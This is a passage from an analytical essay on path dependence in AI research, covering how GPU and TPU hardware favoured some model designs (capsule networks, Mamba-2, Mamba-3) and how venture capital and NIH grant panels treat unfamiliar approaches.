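Some of Hooker's other examples are weaker. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. He was unlucky with hardware, but no inferior rival won as a result. Hooker also points out that LISP, the main programming language of AI until the 1990s, suited symbolic AI much better than neural networks. But John McCarthy had created LISP for symbolic AI, so it suited that approach partly because the approach was popular.

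Hooker also blames unsuitable hardware for much of the three decades it took deep neural networks to gain acceptance. This is plausible for networks as large as the one that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, but less so for small ones, which a 1969 supercomputer could have trained if anyone had known the method.

### Capsule networks and the cost of unusual code

In 2017 Hinton and two colleagues published the capsule network, a design poorly suited to GPUs. Standard image networks at the time recognised features such as an eye or a nose but were poor at representing how those features fitted together, and they handled rotated objects badly. A capsule is a small group of units that represents a feature along with properties such as its position and angle. Each capsule sends its output to the capsules in the next layer whose predictions agree with its own.

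*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes an attempt to run capsule networks. The calculations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and TPUs, because engineers had tuned a small set of standard routines for those chips and capsules needed different ones. Tools that generate new routines automatically were unreliable. In one test on a standard image operation, an hour's search produced code that was still eight times slower than it should have been. The best solution was to build capsules out of existing routines, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

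Capsule networks had a famous inventor and came out of Google, so a lack of prestige or money probably doesn't explain these difficulties. But Barham and Isard measured speed, not accuracy. Their results show that chips and software put capsules at a disadvantage, but not whether capsules would have beaten rival approaches without it.

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to measure the problem more broadly. They tested between 63 and 65 functions from each of three popular machine learning libraries on a GPU and a TPU. The sample included the most widely used functions and others chosen at random from every level of popularity.

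| Library | Functions that fail at least partly on the GPU | Functions that fail at least partly on the TPU | Functions that run slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Four out of five PyTorch functions ran more than ten times slower on the TPU, and a sorting function ran about 6,000 times slower. Popular functions were no less likely to fail, and 46% of the twenty most used in PyTorch failed on the TPU.

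Mince and colleagues acknowledge that these slowdowns probably exaggerate what a working researcher would see, because their tests finished in moments while real training runs for days. The contrast between libraries is more informative. The TPU ran nearly all of JAX but little more than half of PyTorch, so most of the failures came from the software rather than the chip. Google had designed JAX with TPUs in mind, whereas PyTorch gained TPU support later. A company can remove this kind of barrier by paying engineers to write the missing code. The study tested only a move between two chips that specialise in matrix multiplication, and moving to a completely different kind of chip would presumably be harder.

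Both studies describe software that is now several years old, and some of the obstacles have shrunk. Triton, a programming language that OpenAI released in 2021, makes it much easier to write fast new routines for GPUs. Hooker predicted in 2020 that chips would soon handle sparse networks better, and this has partly happened. The H100 can double its matrix speed on sparse data, but only if the zeros follow a fixed pattern.

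### How chips and models adapt to each other

A chip designer has to guess which calculations customers will want two or three years later, when the chip goes on sale. Hooker adds that a chip pays for itself only if that demand lasts more than three years. Matrix multiplication is the safest guess because every popular model uses it.

Model designers then adapt to the chips. Austin and colleagues explain how the transformer has evolved to run well on current hardware, and warn that a 20% gain on a benchmark is worthless if it makes the model 20% less efficient to run. They add that promising designs routinely fail because they are inefficient at scale or because nobody does the work to make them efficient. By 2024 the transformer had accumulated seven years of this work, according to GoombaLab's *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part IV*. Programmers also learn the tools that employers use,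 which makes the next transformer project easier to staff.

These are increasing returns of the kind in Arthur's model. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe the trap this creates for newcomers, in which few people use an unusual chip because little software supports it, and developers don't write the software because the chip has so few users.

One rough measure of the trend is how much arithmetic a calculation must do on each byte to keep a chip busy. For Nvidia's V100, from 2017, the figure was 139 operations per byte fetched from main memory, according to the company's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*. For the H100, launched in 2022, it is 295. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis found that the ratio stayed about the same in the next generation, Blackwell. The speed gap between calculations that do little arithmetic on each byte and those that do a lot therefore widened from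 2017 to 2022, then changed little with Blackwell.

### Mamba-2 adapts to the chip

A rival can also change to suit the chips. Mamba, a state space model from late 2023, updates and reads out its running summary of the text as follows:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

Here xₜ is the input from token t, hₜ is the summary (a list of N numbers) and yₜ is the output. Bₜ controls what the model adds to the summary, Cₜ controls what it reads out, and aₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old summary it keeps. In the original Mamba, each of the N numbers had its own version of aₜ. That made the update flexible but meant it couldn't run on the GPU's matrix circuits.

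In Mamba-2, one value of aₜ applies to the whole summary. Writing out all the updates up to token t then gives

yₜ = Σₛ (aₛ₊₁ × … × aₜ)(Cₜ · Bₛ)xₛ

where the sum runs over every token s up to t. The term Cₜ · Bₛ compares token t with an earlier token s, much as a transformer's attention does, and a GPU can calculate all the comparisons within a block of text as one matrix multiplication. The model passes its summary along only between blocks. For a text of 8,192 tokens in blocks of 64, the awkward step-by-step part covers 128 blocks instead of 8,192 tokens.

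Dao and Gu (2024) report in *Transformers are SSMs* that the new core ran two to eight times faster than the old one. It also made larger summaries practical. Because Mamba-2 resembled a transformer mathematically, its developers could reuse many of the methods engineers had developed for training transformers on large numbers of chips. In Arthur's model, such reuse makes lock-in less likely. As people adopted the design, engineers writing for PyTorch used Triton to combine its five main routines into one, which made them 1.5 to 2.5 times faster.

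Lahoti, Li and colleagues, a team that includes both designers of Mamba-2, write in *Mamba-3* (2026) that the redesign gave up some flexibility in return for faster training. As a result, the redesigned model performs worse than the original when both generate text at the same speed.

An earlier simplification weakened the models more obviously. Some of Mamba's predecessors used complex numbers, which allow a summary to rotate as well as shrink. Mamba dropped them for efficiency, and Mamba-2 simplified the design further. A model that can only shrink its old summary can't flip it back and forth, so it has trouble telling whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. Minsky and Papert had used a similar task to show the limits of perceptrons. Mamba-3 brings back rotation with little extra computation, using a technique already used in transformers to track word order. It is almost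 perfect on some arithmetic tasks where Mamba-2 does no better than guessing.

Mamba-2 was adapted to the chip only for training, when a model can process many tokens at once. To generate text, a model has to produce tokens one after another, and a Mamba model then does about 2.5 operations per byte of data moved, less than 1% of what an H100 needs to stay busy. One variant of Mamba-3 does up to four times as much arithmetic in about the same time and is more accurate, but its training routines take twice as long.

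Mamba's history suggests that a rival design can be adapted without a frontier lab's budget, since the Mamba-3 team came from two universities and two start-ups. But the team took more than two years to recover an ability that earlier designs had lost in exchange for speed. Capsule networks were harder to adapt because they needed a different kind of calculation.

### When a hardware win is deserved

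The obvious objection to Hooker is that running well on cheap hardware is a merit, because an idea that is excellent in theory is of little use to people who can't afford to run it. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe this view without fully accepting it. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has argued that the methods that make the best use of growing compute will win in the end. On that view, deep learning "won fair and square".

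Part of matrix multiplication's advantage would exist on any chip that keeps its memory apart from its arithmetic circuits, because the method does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. An advantage that exists only because engineers wrote software for one method and not another owes much more to historical accident. A fair test would determine whether the rival method, given suitable chips and software, would have produced better results for the same total cost, including the cost of developing them.

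Whether a new chip is worth developing depends on how much its funder spends on computing. In 2020, Hooker put the cost of developing one at $30 million to $80 million. If a suitable chip would cut the cost of computing by 10%, a lab that spends $1 billion a year on computing would recover $80 million in about ten months. A university group that spends $1 million a year would need 800 years. A new chip for a rival approach could therefore be worthwhile only to the largest companies, and if they are satisfied with what they have, nobody will pay for it.

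An approach that suits the chip poorly can still win if its advantage is large enough. The arithmetic in attention grows roughly with T²N, where T is the number of tokens and N is the length of the lists the model compares. In a state space model with a summary of similar size, it grows with TN². The two are equal when T = N, so if N is 128, they break even at 128 tokens. If the chip does the state space model's arithmetic fifteen times more slowly, the break-even point moves to 1,920 tokens, only a few pages of text. (The saving on the whole model is smaller, because much of its computation happens outside these layers.) When an approach's advantage grows with the size of the task, a fixed slowdown only raises the size at which it becomes faster, but an approach that is just twice as efficient at every size could always be slower on that chip.

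Text diffusion models refine a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it one token at a time. They suit GPUs well because they work on many tokens at once, and they usually contain a transformer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware tuned for transformers may lead the field to neglect text diffusion, but if the approach loses, hardware is unlikely to be the main reason.

It is unclear whether capsule networks meet the test for remediable lock-in. Researchers knew in 2019 that the chips put capsules at a disadvantage, and Google could have paid for better software, but nobody had shown that the resulting networks would be worth the expense.

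### Chips for other kinds of computation

Hooker listed several riskier kinds of hardware in 2020. Some chips calculate with analog signals inside the memory, which avoids moving the data. Neuromorphic chips suit sparse calculations because their artificial neurons stay inactive until a signal arrives. Optical chips compute with light.

Governments have been important funders of this research because it has few immediate customers. DARPA committed $1.5 billion to a programme on new electronics in 2018, and China announced a $47 billion semiconductor fund the same year, though much of that money was for more conventional chips. Hooker doubted that these sums were enough, because hardware made from new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop. In 2024 Intel delivered a neuromorphic computer with 1.15 billion artificial neurons to Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre.

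Private investors have mostly preferred chips that run existing kinds of models faster. Cerebras and Groq raised large sums for designs that keep much more memory close to the arithmetic circuits, and both have attracted customers by running standard transformers quickly. Some of the engineers behind *How to Scale Your Model* have moved to MatX, a start-up that designs chips for large language models. Some of the more exotic research serves the same purpose. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg mention Stella Nera, an experimental chip design that approximates matrix multiplication using additions and stored tables.

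None of these chips appears to have changed which large models companies build. The transformer's rivals have made progress by working well on the usual chips. Lahoti and colleagues cite large hybrid models from Nvidia, Tencent and others that combine attention with Mamba-2 or similar layers. Nvidia's involvement suggests that the leading chip company has little reason to defend the transformer, as long as its replacement also relies on matrix multiplication. An approach that needs a different kind of chip would probably need many customers to want that chip for other purposes, as they did with GPUs in the 2000s.

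## How venture investors choose, and what familiarity does to the choice

Venture capital firms provide much of the private money for new chips and new kinds of AI model. A venture firm raises a fund from outside backers (limited partners), such as pension funds and university endowments. It buys shares in young companies over the next few years, and has about ten years from the start of the fund to sell the shares and pay the backers. Its best results usually come when a company lists on a stock exchange in an initial public offering (IPO). Fewer than 0.5% of the firms founded in the United States each year get venture capital, but those that do account for nearly half of American IPOs, according to *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021).

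Many of these companies have no revenue when they ask for money, and some have no product. Investors with so little evidence often rely on people they know and backgrounds they recognise. This habit could keep money away from an unfamiliar approach to AI, but it could also be a sensible way to judge companies when better information doesn't exist.

### How deals reach investors

Venture firms often invest together in groups called syndicates. A firm that lets another into a promising deal expects a similar invitation later, so well-connected firms hear about more companies. They also get a second opinion on each one.

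Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu (2004), in *Who You Know Matters*, estimated how much these connections are worth. They studied American venture firms from 1980 to 2003 and treated two firms as connected if they had backed the same company in the previous five years. One of their measures gives more weight to connections with firms that are themselves well connected. If Aᵢⱼ is 1 when firms i and j are connected and 0 when they aren't, firm i's score is

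cᵢ = a × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼcⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other firms and a is a constant that gives the equations a solution. If four firms have each invested only with a fifth, for example, the fifth firm's score is twice that of the others.

The average fund listed or sold 34.2% of its companies. Funds whose firms were one standard deviation better connected listed or sold about two percentage points more, or five points more within California. A company's chance of surviving its first funding round rose from 66.8% to 72.4% when its lead investor was better connected by the same amount. Hochberg and colleagues measured the connections before the results came in, and they controlled for each firm's experience and past performance. But other investors may have sought out a firm because they could see skills that the data don't capture.

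Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, tried to separate skill from luck in venture investing. Their data covered 46,013 investments from 1961 to 2008, according to IESE (2019), Samila's business school. About a fifth of the investments led to an IPO. Each extra IPO among a venture firm's first ten investments predicted an IPO rate about 1.6 percentage points higher on its later investments.

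The researchers then predicted each firm's early success from the results of other firms that had invested in the same industry, state, year and stage of company. This removes the effect of any talent for picking or advising particular companies, yet the later advantage was just as large. Early winners were also no better at choosing new industries and regions to enter. But their access to deals changed. They joined larger syndicates and invested in later rounds, when a company's prospects are clearer. Founders and other investors had apparently mistaken good timing for skill and offered these firms better deals.

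This is a form of increasing returns. A firm that happened to back neural networks at the right moment would see more of the best companies afterwards and have more say over which of them got money. But the advantage fades over a decade or more, so early luck would not permanently decide which firms make these choices.

### Judging the founders

Investors turn down most proposals after a fairly brief look. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 885 investors at 681 firms. According to Atiyenur Uygur's notes on the paper, about a quarter of opportunities lead to a meeting with the company's managers, a third of those reach a meeting of the firm's partners, and roughly half of those go on to detailed checks. By that count, about one proposal in 24 gets detailed checks. The investors said they considered the management team somewhat more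 important than the product or technology.

*Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2014) reports a field experiment that tested whether investors behave that way. In the summer of 2013, the experimenters sent nearly 17,000 emails about 21 real start-ups to about 4,500 active investors on AngelList, a website where start-ups look for money from wealthy individuals. Every email described the business. If AngelList considered the founders' backgrounds, the company's sales or user growth, or its existing investors impressive enough to show, the experimenters varied at random whether the email included that information.

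Investors clicked to learn more about the company in 16.5% of the emails they opened. Information about the founders raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points. Information about growth raised it by 1.6 points and information about existing investors by 1.0, but neither increase was statistically significant. The experiment is evidence that founders matter, but it is weaker evidence that they matter more than growth, because the two estimates are so close.

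AngelList counted a founder's background as impressive if it included, for example, Stanford, Harvard or MIT, or a job at Google or PayPal. Investors may like such founders because the names are familiar, or because people with those backgrounds run companies better. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) argue that choosing by team is rational. If investors used founders' credentials only to judge the quality of the idea, specialists in the start-up's industry should have relied on them less than other investors did, but they responded to them just as strongly. This suggests that investors believe the founders themselves matter, but it doesn't rule out bias, because specialists could share other investors' preference for famous universities.

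Franke and colleagues looked more directly at similarity in *What you are is what you like* (2006). In a conjoint experiment, 51 respondents rated invented founding teams whose features the researchers varied systematically. The venture capitalists among them favoured teams whose training and professional experience resembled their own.

An engineer may be better at judging other engineers, and so more confident about the good ones. Ratings of invented teams can't show whether this is true, because the teams never went on to succeed or fail. The sample was also small, and people may choose differently when their own money and reputation are at risk.

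### Choosing partners

*The Cost of Friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2012) examined how similarity between co-investors relates to their results, using data on 3,510 venture capitalists who invested in 11,895 companies between 1975 and 2003. It compared actual pairs of co-investors with pairs that could have formed but didn't, and checked how often the actual pairs' companies went public.

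| What the two investors share | Chance that they invest together | Chance that the company succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees from top universities | 8.5% higher | 9% higher with one such investor, and a further 11% with two |
| The same university | 20.5% higher | 22% lower (same undergraduate school) |
| The same ethnic minority | 22.8% higher | 25% lower |
| A former employer | Higher | 18% lower |

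Investors were therefore most drawn to the kinds of similarity associated with worse results. This is compatible with the benefits of a good network, because a firm can have many connections without preferring partners from the same college.

Similar investors might do badly because they fund weaker companies, or because they make worse decisions about equally promising ones. Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan found that pairs with a lot in common did choose somewhat less attractive deals, but that this explained little of their worse performance. They attribute most of it to poor decisions after the investment. The study is therefore strong evidence that similarity harms how investors oversee companies, but much weaker evidence that it leads them to fund the wrong ones. The published version, *The cost of friendship* (2016), adds that the harm was greatest in early-stage investments.

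European investors also cluster. *How Networked are European Venture Capitalists* (2026) reports that firms that had invested together had much more similar network positions than randomly chosen pairs that hadn't. Some of that similarity is automatic, since any two members of a syndicate share its other members as partners.

### Paying in stages

Investors usually fund projects in stages. They buy a small stake, see what the company achieves, and then decide whether to invest more. Suppose it costs $2 million to test an idea that has a 10% chance of working. If it works, another $20 million will build a company worth $100 million. An investor who had to commit all $22 million at the start would expect to lose $12 million. By paying in stages, the investor expects to gain 0.1 × (100 − 20) − 2 = $6 million, because the investor spends the $20 million only if the test succeeds.

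Staging makes long shots affordable only if the test is cheap. If the test costs $10 million instead of $2 million, the expected gain of $6 million becomes an expected loss of $2 million. An approach to AI has this problem if it can't produce useful results until someone has trained a very large model or built a new kind of chip.

The early investor also depends on others to pay for the later stage. If the chance that they will is q, the expected gain is 8q − 2, in millions of dollars, so the test isn't worth funding if q is below 25%. If the company needs three more rounds and the investors in each are 60% likely to agree, the chance of getting through all three is about 22%, which is too low for the early investor to fund the test.

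An investor who has nothing against an unfamiliar approach may therefore still turn it down because they expect other investors to be put off. Janeway and colleagues note that early investors have to forecast what later ones will want, which gives them a reason to move into the same fields at the same time. The forecast can be self-fulfilling, because an approach that nobody expects others to fund will never produce the results that might have changed investors' minds.

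Well-known investors can break this deadlock, since their support improves a company's prospects. *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, by Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, describes a separate experiment on AngelList's job site. Job seekers showed significantly more interest in a start-up when they were told it had a top-tier investor, and the effect was stronger for companies at an earlier stage. Following a famous investor can therefore be sensible even if that investor is no better than others at judging technology.

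### Betting on a few large successes

About half of venture-backed start-ups end up worth nothing to their investors, and a tenth of investments produce 85% of the returns, according to studies cited in *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013). Suppose a fund with those proportions puts $10 million into each of ten companies and triples its money. One company would return $255 million, and the other nine would return a total of $45 million, half of the $90 million invested in them.

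Such lopsided returns should make investors more willing to try strange ideas. An investor who backs a failure can lose only the money invested, but one who turns down a success can miss a gain hundreds of times larger. The venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999 and sold its stake in 2005 for $4 billion, or 320 times as much. David Cowan, a partner at the rival firm Bessemer, had reportedly asked "Students? A new search engine?" and refused to meet the founders, who were renting a friend's garage.

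Bessemer's mistake didn't keep Google from getting money, because one willing investor was enough. The preferences of the average investor therefore matter less than the variety among investors. If each firm independently has a 2% chance of backing an unfamiliar approach, the chance that at least one of fifty firms does so is 64%. With nine firms, it is 17%. If the firms copy each other or share blind spots, adding more firms raises the chance much less.

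Venture money has become concentrated enough for this to matter. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, worry that a small number of investors influence the direction of radical technological change. They found that the top fifty firms raised over half of all venture capital between 2014 and 2018. In 2024, nine firms raised nearly half the money that went to American venture funds, according to Carta's *With fewer deals and fewer new funds, VC dollars are growing more concentrated*. Firms raise a new fund only every few years, so a single year looks more concentrated than a five-year total. Smaller firms can still pay for an inexpensive first test, but they can't fund a company through the later rounds.

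### Which approaches suit a venture fund

Lerner and Nanda also argue that only a very narrow band of innovations meets venture investors' requirements. For forty years, most American venture capital has gone to two broad areas, information technology and biotechnology. Whether an approach to AI meets investors' requirements depends on at least three things, none of which is quite the same as its long-run merit.

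Investors want quick demonstrations. A start-up can often build a product on an existing neural network within months, and the investor can try it in a meeting. Hardware made from new materials may take longer to develop than the fund lasts. Even when an idea eventually works, a long wait lowers the annual return. A tenfold return is worth about 26% a year if it arrives after ten years, but only about 9% a year if it takes 26 years, the time between the back-propagation results of 1986 and the ImageNet contest of 2012. A venture investor who had foreseen the success of neural networks in 1986 would still have had good reason to put the money elsewhere.

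Investors also want software margins, where each new customer brings in much more than it costs to serve. A company that has trained one general model can sell it to millions of people, though it has to pay for the compute behind every answer. The expert systems of the 1980s needed specialists to write new rules for each subject. An approach that needs such work for every customer grows more like a consulting firm, and investors value it like one, even if its answers are more reliable.

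The third attraction is that spending brings predictable gains. Developers of transformers have been able to forecast roughly how much a model's predictions will improve with more compute and data. Early investors can more easily believe there will be a next round, because later investors will have some idea of what their money will buy. In 1970, by contrast, nobody could have said when the missing training method for neural networks would arrive or what it would cost. Predictability may also explain why investors accept the enormous costs of frontier labs, even though venture capital usually favours cheap experiments. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) describes limited partners as having tolerated "unprecedented concentration" in such companies, but suggests that their patience could run out.

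The transformer's closest rivals also score fairly well on all three. A team can test a state space model at small scale, sell it as software and measure how it improves with size. The pressure mostly affects approaches that need new hardware, unpredictable research or a lot of human work for each use.

The range of businesses that venture investors favor can also change. Janeway and colleagues describe how cloud computing, which arrived in 2006, let start-ups rent computers by the hour instead of buying them. This made it cheaper to test software companies, so investors tested many more of them. Businesses that gained nothing from the cloud were no worse than before, but investors may have given them less attention because others had become easier to test.

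### When money is plentiful

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups funded during booms were more likely to go bankrupt, but were worth more if they reached an IPO. They followed 12,285 American start-ups that first received early-stage money between 1985 and 2004. A company first funded in a busy quarter (at the 75th percentile for the number of companies funded) had a 35% chance of bankruptcy, compared with 20% for one funded in a quiet quarter (at the 25th). Among companies that reached an IPO, those from busy quarters were worth about $54 million more than those from quiet ones. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

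More failures and larger successes together suggest that investors were taking bigger risks in booms. If they had just become careless, the successes should have been worse too. Part of the difference arose because different investors were active in booms, but the same firms also changed what they funded. Only the experienced firms clearly had larger successes, so the less experienced ones may have taken bigger risks without benefiting from them.

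The link could also run the other way, with exciting but risky inventions starting the boom. To allow for this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at the money raised five to eight quarters earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and endowments often set a single budget for buyout and venture funds, so a good period for buyouts sends extra money to start-ups regardless of what inventors are doing. The estimated effects were even larger when the researchers used only the changes in venture funding that buyout fundraising predicted. The method assumes that buyout fundraising doesn't predict riskier times for start-ups two years later, which is debatable, since easy credit might encourage both.

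The result is a serious objection to the idea that abundant funding must narrow the range of approaches. In their work on the risk that later funding will be unavailable, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf even propose that extremely novel technologies may need an investment boom to get through their early years.

Early investors' choices also depend on how later investors spend their money. Janeway and colleagues review a 2021 study by Shai Bernstein and others of the surge of money into large, mature start-ups after 2014. As the surge grew, investors funded fewer early-stage companies, especially in the industries where it was greatest. In the study's model, a few large investors prefer to write bigger cheques rather than more of them. Early investors then do best by backing the few companies likely to get those cheques, and customers end up with fewer alternatives. Early investors in the model would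 try more ideas if the same money paid for more late rounds.

Recent figures look more like the narrowing case. Walker (2026) reports in *More money, fewer startups* that investment in the first few rounds of American start-ups rose 57% from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, while the number of rounds rose only 2%. But the figures cover every industry, and a similar number of companies could still include a wider or narrower range of approaches to AI.

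A bust may not help the neglected approaches either. Janeway and colleagues cite Richard Townsend's finding that, after the dot-com crash, venture firms with heavy losses in information technology became more likely to stop funding companies in other fields, such as biotechnology. Those companies lost support for reasons unrelated to their prospects. If today's AI companies disappointed their investors, start-ups working on alternatives could lose their funding too.

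New industries can also narrow to a single design without venture capital. Janeway and colleagues describe studies of 46 new products, including cars, televisions and penicillin, that companies brought to market well before a formal venture industry existed. Many firms entered each market, and most later disappeared. One explanation is that customers and producers had learned which design they preferred. So a shrinking range of approaches is, on its own, weak evidence that investors caused the narrowing.

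### From people to methods

Almost none of this research measures how investors choose between technical approaches. The studies of networks and similarity compare firms, investors and founders. The AngelList experiment compared different emails about the same start-up, so the technology was the same in every comparison. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's patent counts come closer to measuring this, but a company can earn many patents by improving the dominant method.

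Still, investors who prefer certain people could end up favouring certain methods. A former Google engineer has a background that investors recognise and is likely to have learned the methods that Google uses. If researchers on a neglected approach work mostly in less famous laboratories, they would find it harder to raise money, even from an investor with no opinion about the approach. To measure this, researchers could show investors pairs of proposals with the same founders, market and early results but different technical methods, and vary which founders go with which method.

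An investor who cares mainly about the founders may accept even an unfamiliar approach from a researcher with a great reputation. Approaches with neither early results nor a famous advocate are therefore in the worst position to raise venture money.

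## How grant panels treat unfamiliar research

Researchers who can't interest venture investors can apply to a public agency or foundation for a grant. The scientists who judge the proposals understand the work better than most investors do, but many built their careers on the established approach. Most of the evidence on how they choose comes from medicine, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds enough projects for economists to compare them.

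### How a panel scores a proposal

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) describes how the NIH awarded its main project grant, which averaged $1.7 million over three to five years. Up to three members of a panel read each application and scored its significance, innovation, approach, investigator and institution. The panel dropped the weakest third to half without discussion. After it discussed the rest, every member voted anonymously. The NIH averaged the votes, ranked the applications and, with few exceptions, funded them in order until the money ran out, which left more than 80% of applicants without a grant.

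Earlier success helped applicants in several ways. The investigator's record was part of the score, and panels expected such strong preliminary results that researchers often applied with work they had nearly finished. Groups therefore needed funding before they could produce the results that panels expected. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* argues, without measurements, that this favours established frameworks, because researchers using them can more easily show that a project is feasible. Grant winners also go on to serve on panels, and their grants pay for students who learn their methods and later submit proposals of their own. Since 2025, NIH reviewers have judged only whether the investigator and institution are adequate, without giving them a numerical score, which should reduce the advantage of a strong record.

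In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that researchers who believe the NIH is biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. Their proposals would then deserve lower scores, even from a fair panel.

### New to the reviewer and new to the field

A proposal can be unfamiliar to one reviewer or new to everyone. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that reviewers treat these cases very differently. They ran a real competition at an American medical school for short proposals on hormone-related diseases. They assigned the 150 proposals to reviewers at random and didn't reveal who had written them. Each of the 142 reviewers, all researchers, scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores.

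To measure how close a reviewer was to a proposal, the study used the standard subject headings that librarians assign to medical papers. If pₖ is 1 when heading k applies to the proposal and 0 otherwise, and rₖ is the number of the reviewer's papers with that heading, their similarity is

Σₖ pₖrₖ / (√Σₖ pₖ² × √Σₖ rₖ²)

The overlap between a reviewer's subject headings and a proposal's is 0 when they share none and approaches 1 when the reviewer has written about the same mix of subjects. The reviewers furthest from a proposal scored it about one point higher than the closest ones did, so reviewers did not favour what they already knew. Distance caused the difference, because reviewers were assigned at random. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more of a proposal's faults.

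A proposal's novelty was the share of its pairs of headings that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for the subject, the author's publications and citations, and the proposal's length and format. But scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

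The evidence on novelty is weaker because nobody can assign novelty at random. Some pairs of subjects have never appeared together because combining them is a bad idea, and Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were less promising.

In a study of almost 100,000 NIH applications, Li found that reviewers favoured work close to their own. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Because good applicants get cited more, Li compared applicants cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in the application's quality.

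Li also found that panels separated good applications from bad ones more accurately when a close reviewer was present. Li measured quality by citations to papers on the proposed work, including work that the NIH had turned down. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise slightly outweigh the harm from bias. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

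These findings can be reconciled because Boudreau's reviewers worked alone on anonymous proposals, while NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and could argue for them in a meeting. A specialist might well find more faults in an unsigned proposal and still speak up for a respected colleague. But Li's measure of quality depends on citations, and papers in a popular field have more potential readers to cite them, so good work on a neglected approach could count as low quality. The study can show that close reviewers pick better projects by the field's current standards, but not whether those standards undervalue an entire approach.

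Discussion may also make panels more cautious. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, showed 333 reviewers fake scores attributed to other experts, then let them change their own. Reviewers lowered their scores by an average of 0.73 points after seeing lower ones, but raised them by only 0.46 after seeing higher ones. Many who saw low scores went back and looked for weaknesses.

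This asymmetry works against proposals that divide a panel. Suppose one proposal gets 6 from all three reviewers and another gets 9, 6 and 3. Both average 6. If the reviewer who gave 9 comes down by 0.73 and the one who gave 3 goes up by 0.46, the second proposal's average falls by 0.09, which could decide only a very close contest. The asymmetry was also smaller among reviewers with middling first scores, who could have been shown either higher or lower scores.

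### How one grant leads to another

If the winners of one grant round judge the next, a mild preference for work close to their own could build up or fade. Suppose two approaches each submit the same number of equally good applications to a panel with 20 permanent members, and each member who works on an applicant's approach adds 3.1% to that applicant's chance. If 12 members work on approach A and eight on B, A gets 52.4% of the grants. If the next panel is split between A and B in the same proportion as those grants, A's share falls to 50.6%, and its lead soon disappears.

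The result changes if each approach's share of applications also follows its share of the previous round's grants. If A starts with 60% of both the reviewers and the applications, it gets 62% of the grants, then 65%, and passes 90% after nine rounds. Only the 3.1% comes from Li's data, and Li didn't test it on panels this lopsided. But the example suggests that biased reviewers alone are unlikely to lock in an approach, though they might if applicants are also discouraged.

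There is good evidence that rejection discourages applicants. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs €250,000. It compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers, whose scores were nearly the same, so luck largely decided who got the grant.

| | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
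| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years the narrow winners received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. They had not published more or been cited more, so the first grant seems to have helped in some other way, perhaps through prestige or more time to write the next proposal.

The table implies that, among those who applied for a mid-career grant, 44% of narrow winners and 25% of narrow losers got one. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of all narrow losers would have won a grant. Failure to apply therefore explains a little under a third of the gap in overall success. Bol and colleagues suggest telling narrow losers how close they came, which would be nearly free.

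The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Vincent Traag of Leiden University led a replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, that covered more than 109,000 applications to six funders in Europe and Canada. Near the funding line, 20% of winners and 18% of losers won a later grant from the same funder, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all applicants, earlier winners applied again more often but did not get clearly better scores. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) found that applicants who narrowly missed an NIH grant received $290,000 less than narrow winners in the first five years, but the gap closed in the next five.

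These studies track researchers rather than the approaches they work on. An applicant who narrowly misses a grant, switches to a more popular approach and succeeds counts as a recovery, even though the original approach has lost a researcher. A few such departures hardly matter to an approach with thousands of researchers, but if it has only a dozen, as neural networks did in the United States in the 1970s, losing a few could leave nobody to train students.

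### Star scientists and the cost of changing topic

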